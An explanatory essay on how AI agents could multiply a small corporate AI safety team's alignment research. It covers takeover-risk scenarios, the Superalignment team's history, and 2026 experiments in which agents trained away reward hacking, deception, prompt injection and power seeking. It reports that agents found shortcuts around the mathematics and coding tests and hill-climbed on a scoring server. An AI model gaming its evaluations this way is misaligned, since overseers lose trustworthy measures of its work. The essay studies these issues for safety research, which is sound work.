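# Automated AI researchers as a multiplier for a small AI safety team

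## The small safety team and the automated researcher

Alignment research is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend, and of checking whether they do. The field is young and has few experts. Automating it means having AI agents do part of the work by proposing ideas, writing code, running experiments and reporting results with little human help. Proposals for this are usually written for a whole laboratory with supportive leadership and plenty of computing power. A plan is also needed for the harder case in which a company is close to transformative AI (AI able to do most of the research work that people do, or otherwise to change the world on the scale of the industrial revolution) and only ten to thirty of its employees work seriously on the risk that the AI is misaligned. Such a team probably cannot do the research by hand in the time left. Whether it could do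 so by directing agents depends on how much freedom the company gives the team and how much of the research agents can take over.

### Ten people inside the company

*Ten people on the inside* (Shlegeris, 2025) describes one version of this case. Buck Shlegeris, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, worried that too much planning assumes a responsible developer with a substantial lead over its rivals. Such a developer might require the chance of its AIs escaping in their first year of use to be below 1%. Shlegeris thought competition would quite likely cause real developers to fall short of this standard. His scenario concerns a company in a hurry that is bad at safety measures and unwilling to put much effort into them.

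Ten people at this company worry seriously about a catastrophe from misaligned AI. The company claims to care about AI risk in general but does not take misalignment very seriously, and perhaps least of all the possibility of scheming, in which an AI covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. Like many start-ups, it lets people work on what they want, so the ten have some freedom. But they have little political capital, and they keep their jobs only as long as tolerating them is easier than firing them.

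This puts two constraints on whatever they try. First, it must use little compute (the chip capacity for training and running AI). Shlegeris sometimes pictures the ten with 3% of the company's compute, which several commenters on the post thought was too high. Second, it must require almost nothing from other employees, who will undo any measure that makes their own work harder. A technique that affects colleagues' work must therefore be very simple, but one used only within the team can be as complicated as the team likes.

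The ten can do the same three jobs as a responsible developer. They can collect concrete evidence of the risk, so that more people become willing to act on it. They can install safety measures that make an AI less likely to escape or do other serious damage. And they can do alignment research, aiming to produce a model whose judgement they would be as comfortable as possible relying on. Shlegeris works mainly on safety measures. Automated researchers matter most for alignment research, which also best fits the constraint on colleagues, since experiments that agents run on the team's own chips interrupt nobody. The budget limits this research more than that constraint does.

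Shlegeris believes that ten thoughtful people could substantially reduce the risk from such a company. The comments under his post were less hopeful. One commenter, drawing on experience at Google, said that almost every useful measure disturbs someone's work, because even getting the necessary information means bothering people. The same commenter doubted that ten safety researchers picked at random would accomplish much, and a reply conceded that some of the ten would need unusual drive and political skill. Another commenter pointed out that the company might stop teams from sharing information, stop hiring people who worry about misalignment, or move its most advanced work into a tiny trusted group. These objections apply most strongly to safety measures, but they also apply to research, because a team without access to the newest model can only study older ones.

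Ryan Greenblatt, who had discussed many of these ideas with Shlegeris, later included the small team in one of several scenarios in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025). The scenarios are ordered by how much political will exists to deal with the problem, and so by how much time safety work gets. Plan A assumes strong international cooperation and ten years. In Plan B the US government secures one to three years, and in Plan C a leading company uses a lead of two to nine months to work on misalignment. In Plan D, which has almost no institutional support, a small internal team uses limited compute for research and for preparing a plausibly safe handoff, the point at which people give AI systems the main responsibility for alignment research. In Plan E there is hardly any dedicated effort, and it is best used to build political will.

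Greenblatt's estimate of the risk of an AI takeover rises from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E. These are one researcher's judgements, and the gap between them is more informative than either figure. He concluded that most effort should go into advancing Plans C and D, which makes the people inside AI companies unusually important. Plan D is also demanding for the small team, because a handoff requires grounds for trusting AI systems with the rest of the work, and useful papers alone are not enough.

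### What alignment researchers do all day

Jan Leike, who then co-led OpenAI's alignment effort, described the job in practical terms in Filan's interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). A good part of it is ordinary machine-learning engineering. Researchers implement an experiment, run it and look at the results, much as they would if they only wanted a more capable model. The rest is deciding what to study. Researchers must work out which experiments would improve scalable oversight (the methods by which weaker judges, human or AI, can supervise work they could not evaluate unaided), how to make progress in understanding what happens inside a model, and what to do next after finishing a paper.

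Leike expected the engineering to be automated anyway, because everyone in machine learning wants that. An alignment team's special task would be to automate choosing what to work on. He thought alignment required a lot of this, since the problem is still vague and experts disagree about the most promising directions.

Leike pictured agents taking over one kind of task across the whole team, then another, while people concentrated on whatever remained, rather than an AI system replacing employees one by one. This is why he wanted 99% or 99.9% of the tasks automated. If a share *a* of the work no longer takes people any time, the same people can get through at most 1/(1 − *a*) times as much. That limit is twice the output when half the work is automated and ten times when 90% is, and the hundredfold and thousandfold gains that Leike mentioned need 99% and 99.9%. The formula assumes that the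 remaining tasks take people as much time per unit of output as before. That assumption fails if people must read everything the agents produce and the agents' work is harder to read.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the British government's AI Security Institute sketched how the division of labour between people and agents might shift in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). Early on, agents would improve methods against a given measure of alignment, build test environments and monitor other models for bad behaviour. People would set the targets and the direction of research, judge whether results hold outside the experiment, and put the evidence together. Later, agents would also invent new measures and lines of research, and increasingly write the safety assessments. People would then act like a funding body that reads reports from its grants and decides what to fund next.

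### From a blog post to Superalignment

The proposal predates AI agents capable of carrying it out. In March 2022, Leike argued on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, for a "minimal viable product" for alignment, borrowing the start-up term for the simplest version of a product that is already useful. He meant an AI system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning its more capable successors. That August, OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), which he wrote with two colleagues, made the idea one of three pillars of the company's programme, alongside training on human feedback and training AI to help people evaluate AI. Their case rested on the belief that evaluating alignment research is substantially easier than producing it. If that is true, people could move from doing research to reviewing it with little loss.

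They also listed ways the plan could fail. AI help with evaluation might amplify small biases in the assisting AI. And the least capable model useful for alignment research might already be too dangerous to use without the solution it was supposed to find.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has since made the strategic argument more carefully in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). His standard is AI labour that safely does every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. Building this is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, a system far more intelligent than people. So if people could build the superintelligence alone, they could also build the automated researcher first and then have its help. Automated researchers may also make success possible where people working alone would fail. Carlsmith also argues that once AI labour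 accelerates the development of more capable AI, safety research that still depends on human labour, which is slow and scarce, will probably run out of time.

None of this shows that the first step is feasible. In the 2023 interview, Filan told Leike that an AI that can solve alignment must be smart, creative, able to plan and very good at thinking about misalignment, and that this combination sounds dangerous. Leike answered that the system could work on small, well-defined tasks and would need no long-run goals. People or software would then combine the results. Filan objected that this was hard to reconcile with automating 99.9% of the work, since figuring out what an aligned AI requires is a large part of the difficulty. Leike replied that the agent could have the broader goal as context, while a person judged whether each direction it proposed looked better than their own ideas. He may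 well be right, but the plan still depends on people being able to recognise a good research direction.

OpenAI tried to carry out the plan. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist, to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then run it at great scale. The company gave the project four years and pledged 20% of the compute it had already secured. The team would develop a training method, validate the resulting model, and test the whole process by deliberately training misaligned models and checking whether its techniques caught them.

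OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted less than one year. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that OpenAI then told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Kahn's sources also said the team never received the promised compute. OpenAI said it was integrating the work more deeply with its other research teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024).

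This team had about 25 people, so it was the size of team discussed here. It had a public promise from the company and, for its first months, an influential co-founder to argue for it, while the ten people in Shlegeris's scenario have neither. One case proves little about other companies, but it makes his scenario hard to dismiss as too pessimistic.

Fortune (2024) reported that Leike had joined Anthropic, a rival developer, where his new team would work on automated alignment research among other things. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) described a working example. The researchers gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 each a workspace, a forum shared with the other copies, storage for code, and access to a server that returned a score for every idea. Each copy also got a slightly different and deliberately vague starting point. The copies proposed ideas, ran experiments,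 analysed the results and shared findings with one another. People chose the problem and the score, and they inspected the work for cheating.

### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

Anthropic picked a problem with a single objective measure of success, and said that most alignment problems are not nearly as neat. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) has a similar limit. Its agents worked on ten failures that public benchmarks or automated auditing tools can measure, and the results may not carry over to open-ended research. Bowkis and colleagues, building on a distinction of Leike's, provide terms for the difference between these measurable problems and open-ended ones.

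A crisp task, such as proving a mathematical result, has clear criteria for success that experts agree on. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the answer, for example about what a research paper implies. Fuzziness alone is not necessarily a problem. Nobody can state exact rules for recognising a bus in a photograph, yet people do it reliably and can train an AI on their judgments.

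The trouble comes with hard-to-supervise tasks, meaning fuzzy tasks whose results humans judge in systematically flawed ways. Suppose researchers train a small model to deceive and then find a method that exposes it. Somebody has to decide how much the experiment reveals about whether the company's next large model is scheming. Reviewers who share a mistaken assumption will all err in the same direction, so adding reviewers helps little, and an agent trained to win their approval will learn the mistake too.

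Alignment research has an unusually large share of fuzzy tasks. Researchers can make a model more capable by training it, running a benchmark, adjusting and repeating, but they can't safely test whether it is aligned by putting it where it could do serious harm. They have to rely on substitutes such as honesty tests, attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and experiments on weaker models, and it takes judgement to infer from these whether the model is aligned. Work that looks crisp also involves small judgements. An agent that searches a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the situation, how to interpret what the model did and how to present it.

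### From a question to a decision

An example shows where these judgements come up in a study. Suppose a small safety team wants to know whether the company's next model is honest when it believes nobody is checking. Someone first turns this into a question an experiment can answer and chooses a valid measure of honesty. Agents then write the test and run it in many situations, using whatever compute the team has. These agents are also AI models, perhaps only one generation older than the model under study, so the team also has to consider how far it can rely on them.

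The results then need checking, because the code may contain an error or the test may have measured the model's ability to notice that it was being tested. The sound results are combined into an overall safety assessment, a single estimate of how likely the next model is to be safe in a stated respect. In the programme that Bowkis and colleagues describe, this is the probability that the next model is not scheming. If the estimate looks good enough, the company deploys the model, which then helps to study its own successor. A mistake at this point can therefore affect the research on every later model.

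Last, the company has to act on the result by changing how it trains the model, restricting the model, delaying it, or going ahead. The ten people in Shlegeris's scenario cannot order any of this. They can do a great deal of research without their colleagues' help, but if a finding requires those colleagues to change how they work, the colleagues have to agree.

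## What agents achieve when alignment results can be scored

Running experiments is the part of this chain with the strongest evidence, and nearly all of it comes from problems where a computer can score each attempt. Agents can hill-climb on such problems by changing a method, checking the score, keeping whatever raised it and trying again. Anthropic published two large experiments of this kind in 2026. In April its agents worked on an open research problem, and in August they trained ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small language models. Both times they scored far higher than the human researchers whose results Anthropic compared with theirs. But a high score only helps a small safety team if the method behind it still works on the model the team is worried about, and the two experiments had different results on that point.

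### Learning from a weaker teacher

People may eventually have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Researchers can't test this directly yet, so they substitute a weak model for the human supervisor and a stronger model for the future AI system. The weak model labels a set of examples, making many mistakes, and the stronger model trains on those labels. If the stronger model simply imitates the labels, it learns the mistakes too. Weak-to-strong supervision is the problem of finding a training method that makes the stronger model more accurate than the labels it learned from.

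The nine Claude agents in the April experiment worked with two open models from Alibaba's Qwen family, a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) and a student with 4 billion. Wen, Qiu and colleagues chose this pair for *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* partly because the student was much better than the teacher, and partly because a training run took less than two hours. The main task was to pick the better of two chatbot replies. They held back two other tasks, which were to judge whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct and whether a piece of code is correct.

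Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy the student reaches when it trains on correct labels instead of the teacher's. Suppose the teacher picks the better reply 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that reaches 65% has recovered 5 of the 20 points, so its PGR is 0.25. PGR is 0 when the student only matches its teacher and 1 when it reaches the ceiling.

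Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 at best. The agents reached 0.97 within five days. The agents worked about 800 hours combined, at a total cost of roughly $18,000 for computing and use of the Claude model. In the example above, the researchers would have brought the student to 64.6% and the agents to 79.4%.

Most of the agents' methods combined familiar ideas. One that scored 0.78 first has the untrained student choose between each pair of replies, using several wordings and both orders of the replies, and records how strong each preference is. It then estimates how often the teacher is wrong in different circumstances, such as when the teacher's confidence is low or the student's preference disagrees with the label. It uses Bayes' rule to combine these into a probability that each label is right. The student trains on the probabilities,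 its improved predictions give a better estimate of the teacher's errors, and the cycle runs once more. Other methods were stranger, such as one that scored 0.75 by training only on the half of the examples whose labels best fitted the way the student already grouped similar texts internally. Wen and colleagues had expected many of the successful directions to fail.

The gap between 0.23 and 0.97 probably overstates the difference in research ability. The people tuned published methods, whereas the agents started with working code for those methods and could also invent new ones. The agents also had more time, since two people working eight-hour days for a week put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. And the agents could submit unlimited sets of predictions to a server that scored them on the test data. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made the test set more like a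 practice set, because an agent could keep whichever version happened to do best on it.

These objections matter less to a team of ten than they would in a contest between people and machines. The team mainly wants to know whether it can get 800 hours of competent experimenting done in five days, and on this problem it could.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter Import AI (2026) that proposing research directions was "the only meaningful role a human played in this research". These directions had little detail, with one agent given the hint to try tools for examining the model's internals and another to change the weight given to different examples. Agents without hints drifted towards the same few ideas but still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the people had.

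Clark's remark also leaves out the work of building the test. Wen and colleagues put a lot of effort into making the three tasks hard to solve by shortcuts. In the coding task, for example, they balanced correct and incorrect solutions at every level of difficulty, so a model could not guess the answer from difficulty alone. The agents still found ways around the mathematics and coding tests, so the researchers used only the chat task for hill-climbing.

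### Taking the methods elsewhere

To check whether the agents' methods worked on other tasks, Wen and colleagues then applied two methods from the chat task to the mathematics and coding tasks, adjusting the settings but not the methods. According to Anthropic's summary, the best one reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, where it scored about double the best human-tuned method. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on code. It relied heavily on the student's untrained judgements, which are much less accurate for code than for mathematics.

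In a harder test, the researchers applied one method to Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic production model, using the company's real training infrastructure and a dataset of helpfulness preferences. The best configuration improved the result by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The Decoder reported in *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* that the results had vanished in production.

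Anthropic's summary and The Decoder both describe the method in this trial as the agents' best. The full report identifies it as the label-probability method described above, which scored 0.78 on the chat task. Neither account describes a production-model trial of the method that reached 0.97, and this trial was a single attempt with one idea, so the failure is somewhat less damning than the summary suggests.

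The method failed because it only works if the untrained model leans clearly towards one reply or the other, and on Anthropic's data Sonnet 4's leanings were too faint to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they asked the question badly, since they had the model answer with a single letter, A or B, without reasoning first. A better way of asking might make the method work. They also concluded more generally that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents worked with, and the coding result supports this.

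A small safety team may have the compute to experiment only on small open models, but it needs to know about the company's next model. Every promising method would need another trial on something close to the real model, which takes more compute and quite possibly help from the colleagues who run the company's training systems.

### Repairing a known fault

A better method for weak-to-strong supervision does not by itself make any model safer. Much of a safety team's everyday work is closer to fixing faults in existing models. When someone discovers that a model flatters its users or falls for a certain trick, the team has to train this behaviour out without making the model worse in other ways.

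*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an agent that trains unwanted behaviour out of a model. It appeared in March, a month before the weak-to-strong results. The agent starts with one example of the behaviour and varies it to find which other requests provoke the same failure. It then writes harmful requests of each kind, along with harmless ones that resemble them, and retrains the model on a mixture of these and ordinary training data. After each attempt, it changes the mixture and the training settings. The targets were a failure rate below 5% and a loss of no more than 1% on capability tests, with as few false alarms on harmless requests as possible.

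A3's results on sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong, depend a lot on who wrote the test. On questions that A3 generated but kept out of training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model failed 5.3% of the time after retraining, just above the target. On a sycophancy test from an earlier paper by other researchers, the same retraining cut the failure rate from 68% to 42%. The two tests measure slightly different things, but a team that saw only the 5.3% would have thought the problem nearly solved. The retraining hardly changed the model's capability scores.

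A3 did less well on a Llama model of similar size. That model lost its general skills easily, so the agent used 85% of the training data to preserve them and only 15% for the repair. The sycophancy failure rate fell by little more than two points.

### One round of the August experiment

A3 follows a set procedure and mainly uses supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, let agents choose the training method as well. They picked ten known failures and, for each, a small open model of 2 to 7 billion parameters that had plenty of room to improve. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then looked for ways to fix one failure at a time. The work goes round in a loop:

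1. Before any training, four agents running on a cheaper model survey the literature. They write an entry for each earlier method, detailed enough for another agent to reproduce it, and collect the entries in a shared document.
2. Five researcher agents start in parallel. Each reads the survey and the current leaderboard, searches the web, ranks a few candidate methods and writes up its favourite as a short paper. The paper gives the reasoning, the training objective, the data and the settings, and cites at least five earlier works. It contains no results, because the agent has none yet. The system then freezes the text, so the agent can't adjust its explanation after seeing the score.
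3. A monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, reads the code. It refuses any method that uses benchmark data, or that draws its training data from the agent itself or from a larger model. Another monitor compares the code with the paper and rejects the method if they differ in anything important.
4. The approved program trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one H200, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia.
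5. A separate program tests the trained model. It returns scores to the agent but never any of the test questions.
6. The score and the code go onto a forum and a leaderboard that all five agents can read. The agent begins its next attempt in a fresh session, with a file of notes on what it has already tried.

The loop runs for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stop rising.

The rule against drawing on a larger model makes the exercise harder and more relevant. Without it, an agent could fix a small model by training it to imitate Claude. A team trying to align the most capable model has no more capable, better-behaved model for it to imitate. In 74% of the proposals, the agents instead built training data partly from the target model's own answers.

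### How the score works

Each failure has three to five benchmarks that count towards the score. On each one, Chen and colleagues measure the closed fraction:

closed fraction = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

One of the hallucination benchmarks, for example, tests whether a model makes only claims that a given document supports. The untrained model scored 0.577 out of 1, leaving a gap of 0.423. A method that raised the score to about 0.79 would close half the gap. A negative fraction of the gap closed means training made the model worse.

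The formula is similar to the one for PGR, but the ceiling in the August experiment is a perfect score, which a model with 2 billion parameters may be unable to reach by any method. The ceiling in the weak-to-strong experiment is a level that the same student reached when it had correct labels. A closed fraction of 26% in the August experiment could therefore be poor work, or it could be most of what is possible. Comparing the percentages for two different failures also makes little sense.

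The agent's overall score is the geometric mean of the closed fractions, which for three fractions is the cube root of their product. Fractions of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.37 but a geometric mean of 0.29. If the third fraction is zero, the ordinary average is still 0.33, but the geometric mean is zero. This prevents an agent from getting a good score by fixing the easy benchmarks and ignoring a hard one. For jailbreaks, where a user disguises a harmful request, the benchmarks included adding a string of characters to the request, framing it as role-play and rewording it. A method had to make the model more resistant to all of them.

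### Results on the ten failures

Scores rose on every failure during the search. The table shows what share of the gap the winning method closed on the benchmarks the agents worked on.

| Failure | Behaviour to remove | Target model | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | Qwen3.5-2B | 96% |
| Deception | Stating under pressure what the model knows to be false | Gemma-2-2B | 82% |
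| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in the material it processes | Qwen3.5-2B | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with a disguised harmful request | Phi-4-mini | 67% |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape what it writes | Olmo-3-7B | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or acting on personal information where it should not | Phi-4-mini | 57% |
| Power seeking | Taking harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | Llama-3.2-3B | 41% |
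| Hallucination | Making claims that the given source does not support | Llama-3.2-3B | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently when it does not know | Olmo-3-7B | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | Qwen3.5-2B | 26% |

At least on sycophancy, the agents did much better when they could choose the training method. The winning method steered the model's internal state away from flattery while it wrote its answers, then trained the model to behave like the corrected version. When Chen and colleagues allowed only supervised fine-tuning, the agents closed 4.5% of the gap with any data they chose to construct and 6% with public data, compared with 26% when unrestricted. A3 worked mostly under the same restriction. The agents also gained from reading one another's results. In another sycophancy run, they closed 17% of the gap without the shared forum and leaderboard,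 compared with 23% for the full system over the same number of attempts. Each comparison rests on single runs, and results vary widely between repeated runs, so the forum result in particular is only suggestive.

The agents knew which benchmarks they were trying to improve, so for each failure Chen and colleagues also set aside a held-out benchmark, which the agents did not know about, to test whether improvements carried over. On all ten held-out benchmarks, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model.

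How much this proves depends on how much the held-out benchmark differed from what the agents had worked on. It had to test the same underlying fault in new circumstances. For prompt injection, it tested the model in a setting where it uses software tools. For power seeking, it consisted of unseen games from a collection the agents were already working on. The result on deception covers only lying under pressure, because lying on instruction counts as a different fault.

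One side experiment suggests that a single held-out test is weaker evidence than it looks. Chen and colleagues had a team of agents optimise for just one prompt-injection benchmark. The winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark and 69% on the held-out one. But of the two other benchmarks in the usual set, it closed only 2% of the gap on one and made the model worse by 12% on the other. Anyone who saw only the optimised and held-out benchmarks would have judged the method a success. The researchers concluded that agents should work on as many benchmarks at once as possible, which seems right, and the same advice would apply to held-out tests.

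### The audits

Petri, an open-source auditing tool, is a better test of whether the behaviour has changed. One AI model plays the user, invents a new situation likely to bring out the fault, and talks to the target model for one, three or five turns. Another model scores the transcript from 1 (safest) to 10 according to the worst thing the target did at any point. Chen and colleagues did not use Petri to choose which methods to report, so its scores are free of that kind of selection. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every failure and at almost every conversation length.

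They published more detailed audit scores for two failures, based on three-turn conversations. On prompt injection, the winning method lowered the average score from the untrained model's 8.7 to 2.1. That is 86% of the distance to a score of 1, compared with 79% on the benchmarks. On deception, the method that had closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks lowered the audit score from 7.5 to 5.7, only 28% of the distance. The audit is strict, since a single bad answer determines the score, and it includes situations that the benchmarks never covered. But if the model still lies this readily when an auditor invents the situation, the problem is far from fixed.

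The top-ranked method was also no safer on deception than one from around the middle of the leaderboard, which scored 5.4 in the audit, slightly better than the winner but within the margin of error. On prompt injection, the mid-ranked method scored 2.5, so it had most of the benefit there too. The researchers audited only four methods for each failure, and they can't tell whether gains stop around the middle of the leaderboard or become too small to detect.

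Across the ten failures, the agents reached about 80% of their final benchmark score in the first quarter of a run. If this pattern holds, a team with little compute could stop each run early, lose little real safety, and spend the remaining time on another failure.

### What the capability check let through

Training a model to be more cautious can make it less useful, so Chen and colleagues tested every trained model on general knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions. They disqualified a method if the uncertainty range of its score on any test was entirely below the untrained model's.

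This requirement was lenient. Each test had only 200 or 300 questions, so the uncertainty ranges were wide, and a method failed only if the score dropped by more than roughly 11 to 13 points. All ten winning methods made the model worse at following instructions, and for five of the alignment failures the loss was between 9.5 and 12 points. The winning method for reward hacking, which had the highest closed fraction in the table, lowered the model's mathematics score by 10 points. General knowledge scores mostly held up.

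The appendix accurately describes the check as able to rule out a collapse in capability but not to show that capability is unchanged. But the abstract of the same version says that the methods preserved general capability. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, another version of the paper, says "largely preserving", and its title no longer includes the claim that the agents mitigate failures reliably.

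The losses matter to the small team because its colleagues will not readily accept a repair that leaves the company's model ten points worse at following instructions. More test questions would narrow the ranges and catch such losses, but they would slow scoring.

### Thirty ideas from 28 researchers

To compare the agents with humans, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. The researchers had worked on technical AI safety for an average of two and a half years, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea to write a complete training method under the same rules as the agents. Anthropic then implemented the ideas, trained three copies of the model with each, and scored them in the usual way.

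The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures. They took an average of 6.4 hours to surpass it, though with only seven failures the uncertainty range is wide, about 2 to 11 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

In Anthropic's summary of the experiment, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap on deception across several runs, while the six human ideas closed an average of 20%. The agents' average counts only the best of the many attempts in each run, whereas the human average includes every idea, even those that did badly. According to the summary, the agents' best method also did 20% better than the best human proposal. With the agents at 82%, this puts the best human idea at about 68%.

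The two methods behind those numbers both use the model's own honest answers to train it to answer the same way under pressure as it does without pressure. The human author focused the training on questions where the model had given way. The agents added pairs of prompts that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one, to teach the model to correct false statements without also contradicting true ones. On this failure, an experienced person with one try and no feedback found the same main idea as the agents and got most of the way to their score.

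The agents did much better on other failures. On jailbreaks, they closed 67% of the gap, while the best human idea closed 10%. On three of the seven failures, no human idea that passed the capability check scored above zero.

A large part of this advantage comes from being able to try again. The human researchers submitted their ideas without ever seeing a result, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. Some of those attempts will have scored well by luck, so picking the highest inflates the result. A single attempt is also risky under the scoring rule, because the whole score drops to zero if one benchmark fails to improve or one capability test drops too far. An agent that gets a zero can see which test failed and fix the problem, but the researchers had no second attempt, so even a good idea could be left with a zero.

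Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, and they note that researchers at leading AI companies might have had stronger ideas, with more time and more reason to try hard. They propose that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find. The results support the middle step well, but Chen and colleagues did not test whether people can improve the agents' methods. They found no benefit from giving the agents people's ideas as starting points.

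The experiment doesn't show how the agents would compare with researchers who had a chip, a scoring program and a week. But a ten-person safety team would not spend a week this way if agents could do the work for $4 an hour. For the team, it is enough that the agents produce methods about as good as a competent specialist's within a day or two.

### Larger models and ten failures at once

The April method failed on Sonnet 4, so an obvious concern is whether such methods work on larger models. Chen and colleagues reran each selected method on a model between 1.8 and 4.7 times larger, and the improvement on the held-out benchmark persisted for all ten failures. The larger model sometimes came from a different company, which makes the result more convincing. But the largest had 14 billion parameters, which is small compared with commercial models. The comparison also repeats the training on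 the larger model, so it shows that the procedure still works when it is run again.

Two further runs came closer to the conditions of real work. In one, twelve agents with eight chips each spent a week on GLM-4-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. In the other, another twelve did the same with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. They worked on ten problems together, including deception, sycophancy, and new ones such as self-harm and child safety. Petri audits supplied the scores.

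This required a change to the formula, because the geometric mean over all ten problems would be zero if even one didn't improve, and several were barely present in the untrained model. The researchers therefore took the geometric mean over only the problems that improved, and multiplied it by the fraction of the ten that improved. A method that closes 40% of the gap on each of five problems and does nothing for the others scores 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%.

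The best acceptable results were 22% for the GLM model and 39% for the Qwen model. Both are well below most of the figures in the table, though the comparison is loose because the formula was different and the audits were stricter. Repairing one problem seldom made another significantly worse, but safety did conflict with helpfulness. The highest-scoring attempt on the GLM model reached 48%, more than double the best acceptable result, but it refused more harmless requests than the untrained model did. The researchers had decided in advance to reject any method that measurably increased such refusals, and this rule accounted for 69 of the 73 rejections in that run. If they had not also measured refusals, the agents could easily have produced a model that looked much safer but was more annoying to use.

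In a separate trial, a Claude model improved an early version of a more capable model, which is relevant to whether a team can rely on such systems to align their successors. The researchers did not check in any of these runs whether the improvements last through later, extensive reinforcement learning (training by reward) on other tasks. A team that repairs a model mid-development would therefore have to audit it again at the end.

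## Choosing research questions and ways to measure progress

In the August experiment, people set the research goals before any agent proposed a method. Chen and colleagues chose ten widely studied failures that a deployed model might plausibly show. They read about 25 test examples and 25 model answers for every candidate benchmark and dropped the benchmarks that failed this check. They then gave the agents a briefing that defined the failure as a specific behaviour, listed the model's current score on each benchmark, and hinted at what would raise it. For one hallucination benchmark, the hint was to answer using only what the passage states.

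A small safety team would have to do the same for every failure that worries it. The evidence so far suggests that agents can take over much less of this work than of the experimenting. If they could take over both, ten people might supervise a very large research programme.

### Thirty runs with a researcher's idea and thirty without

Chen and colleagues, however, found that agents reached similar scores whether they started from a human researcher's idea or chose their own direction. In 30 runs, agents started from the ideas the team had collected from human researchers, one per run. They had to implement the idea faithfully, then improve it, and could abandon it only if something else clearly won after a fair trial. The 30 runs in which agents chose their own direction used the same seven failures and the same models. The researchers suggested that current agents may not need guidance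 from experienced people.

That conclusion covers only the choice of method. Both groups worked on failures that people had picked, using benchmarks that people had checked. Each human idea was a proposed way to raise an existing score, and an agent could test it with about half an hour of training. Both groups also read a survey of the published literature, so even the unguided runs started from a great deal of human work. For this reason, Chen and colleagues say the comparison doesn't test whether human ideas help.

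A team can reasonably conclude that it should not spend its time suggesting training methods once it has a good way to score them. But the team learns almost nothing about whether agents would have chosen deception as a problem worth solving, or noticed that the deception benchmarks cover only lying under pressure.

### Many agents, one method

A follow-up on jailbreaks compared teams of five agents given no human ideas, one shared idea, or five different ideas, with seven runs of each. The teams given no ideas did slightly better, but the difference was within the margin of error. Five different ideas widened the search at first, but the effect wore off after about 20 methods.

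Chen and colleagues measured this by sorting the methods into eight families and calculating the Shannon entropy of recent attempts:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of recent methods that belong to family *i*. Entropy is 3 bits when the agents use all eight families equally and 0 when they use only one. Teams with five different ideas started at 1.9 bits and teams with a shared idea at 1.5. By the second half of the run, every kind of team was near 0.4 bits, the entropy when about 92% of the methods belong to one family and the rest to another.

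In the main runs, too, most methods for a given failure took the same approach. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following an earlier paper. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. The agents did switch to a different kind of training on two failures when it scored better, and a wider search was not associated with better scores. But if the dominant approach in the literature has a weakness that the benchmarks miss, adding agents will mostly produce more methods with the same weakness.

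In two further runs, the agents had to propose less predictable methods. Another model with web search gave each proposal a novelty score from 1 to 100 based on how surprising it was, and only proposals scoring above 60 went on to training. The winning method's score rose from 39 to 64 on sycophancy and from 42 to 66 on power seeking, compared with 36 and 41 for the human ideas. Benchmark results were at least as good as without the filter. In the audits, the novel method for power seeking was much safer than the ordinary one, but the novel method for sycophancy was worse than the ordinary one and barely better than no training. A novelty filter takes few enough resources to be worth trying, but the team still needs an independent test to tell whether a novel method is safer than the ordinary one.

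### When the score is the wrong target

The prompt-injection run with a single benchmark produced a method that failed on other tests of the same fault. Chen and colleagues repeated this on jailbreaks at a larger scale. Each of three eight-agent teams worked on a different benchmark, and together the teams trained and scored 453 methods. The median agent's best method closed 69%, 24% and 79% of the gap on the three benchmarks.

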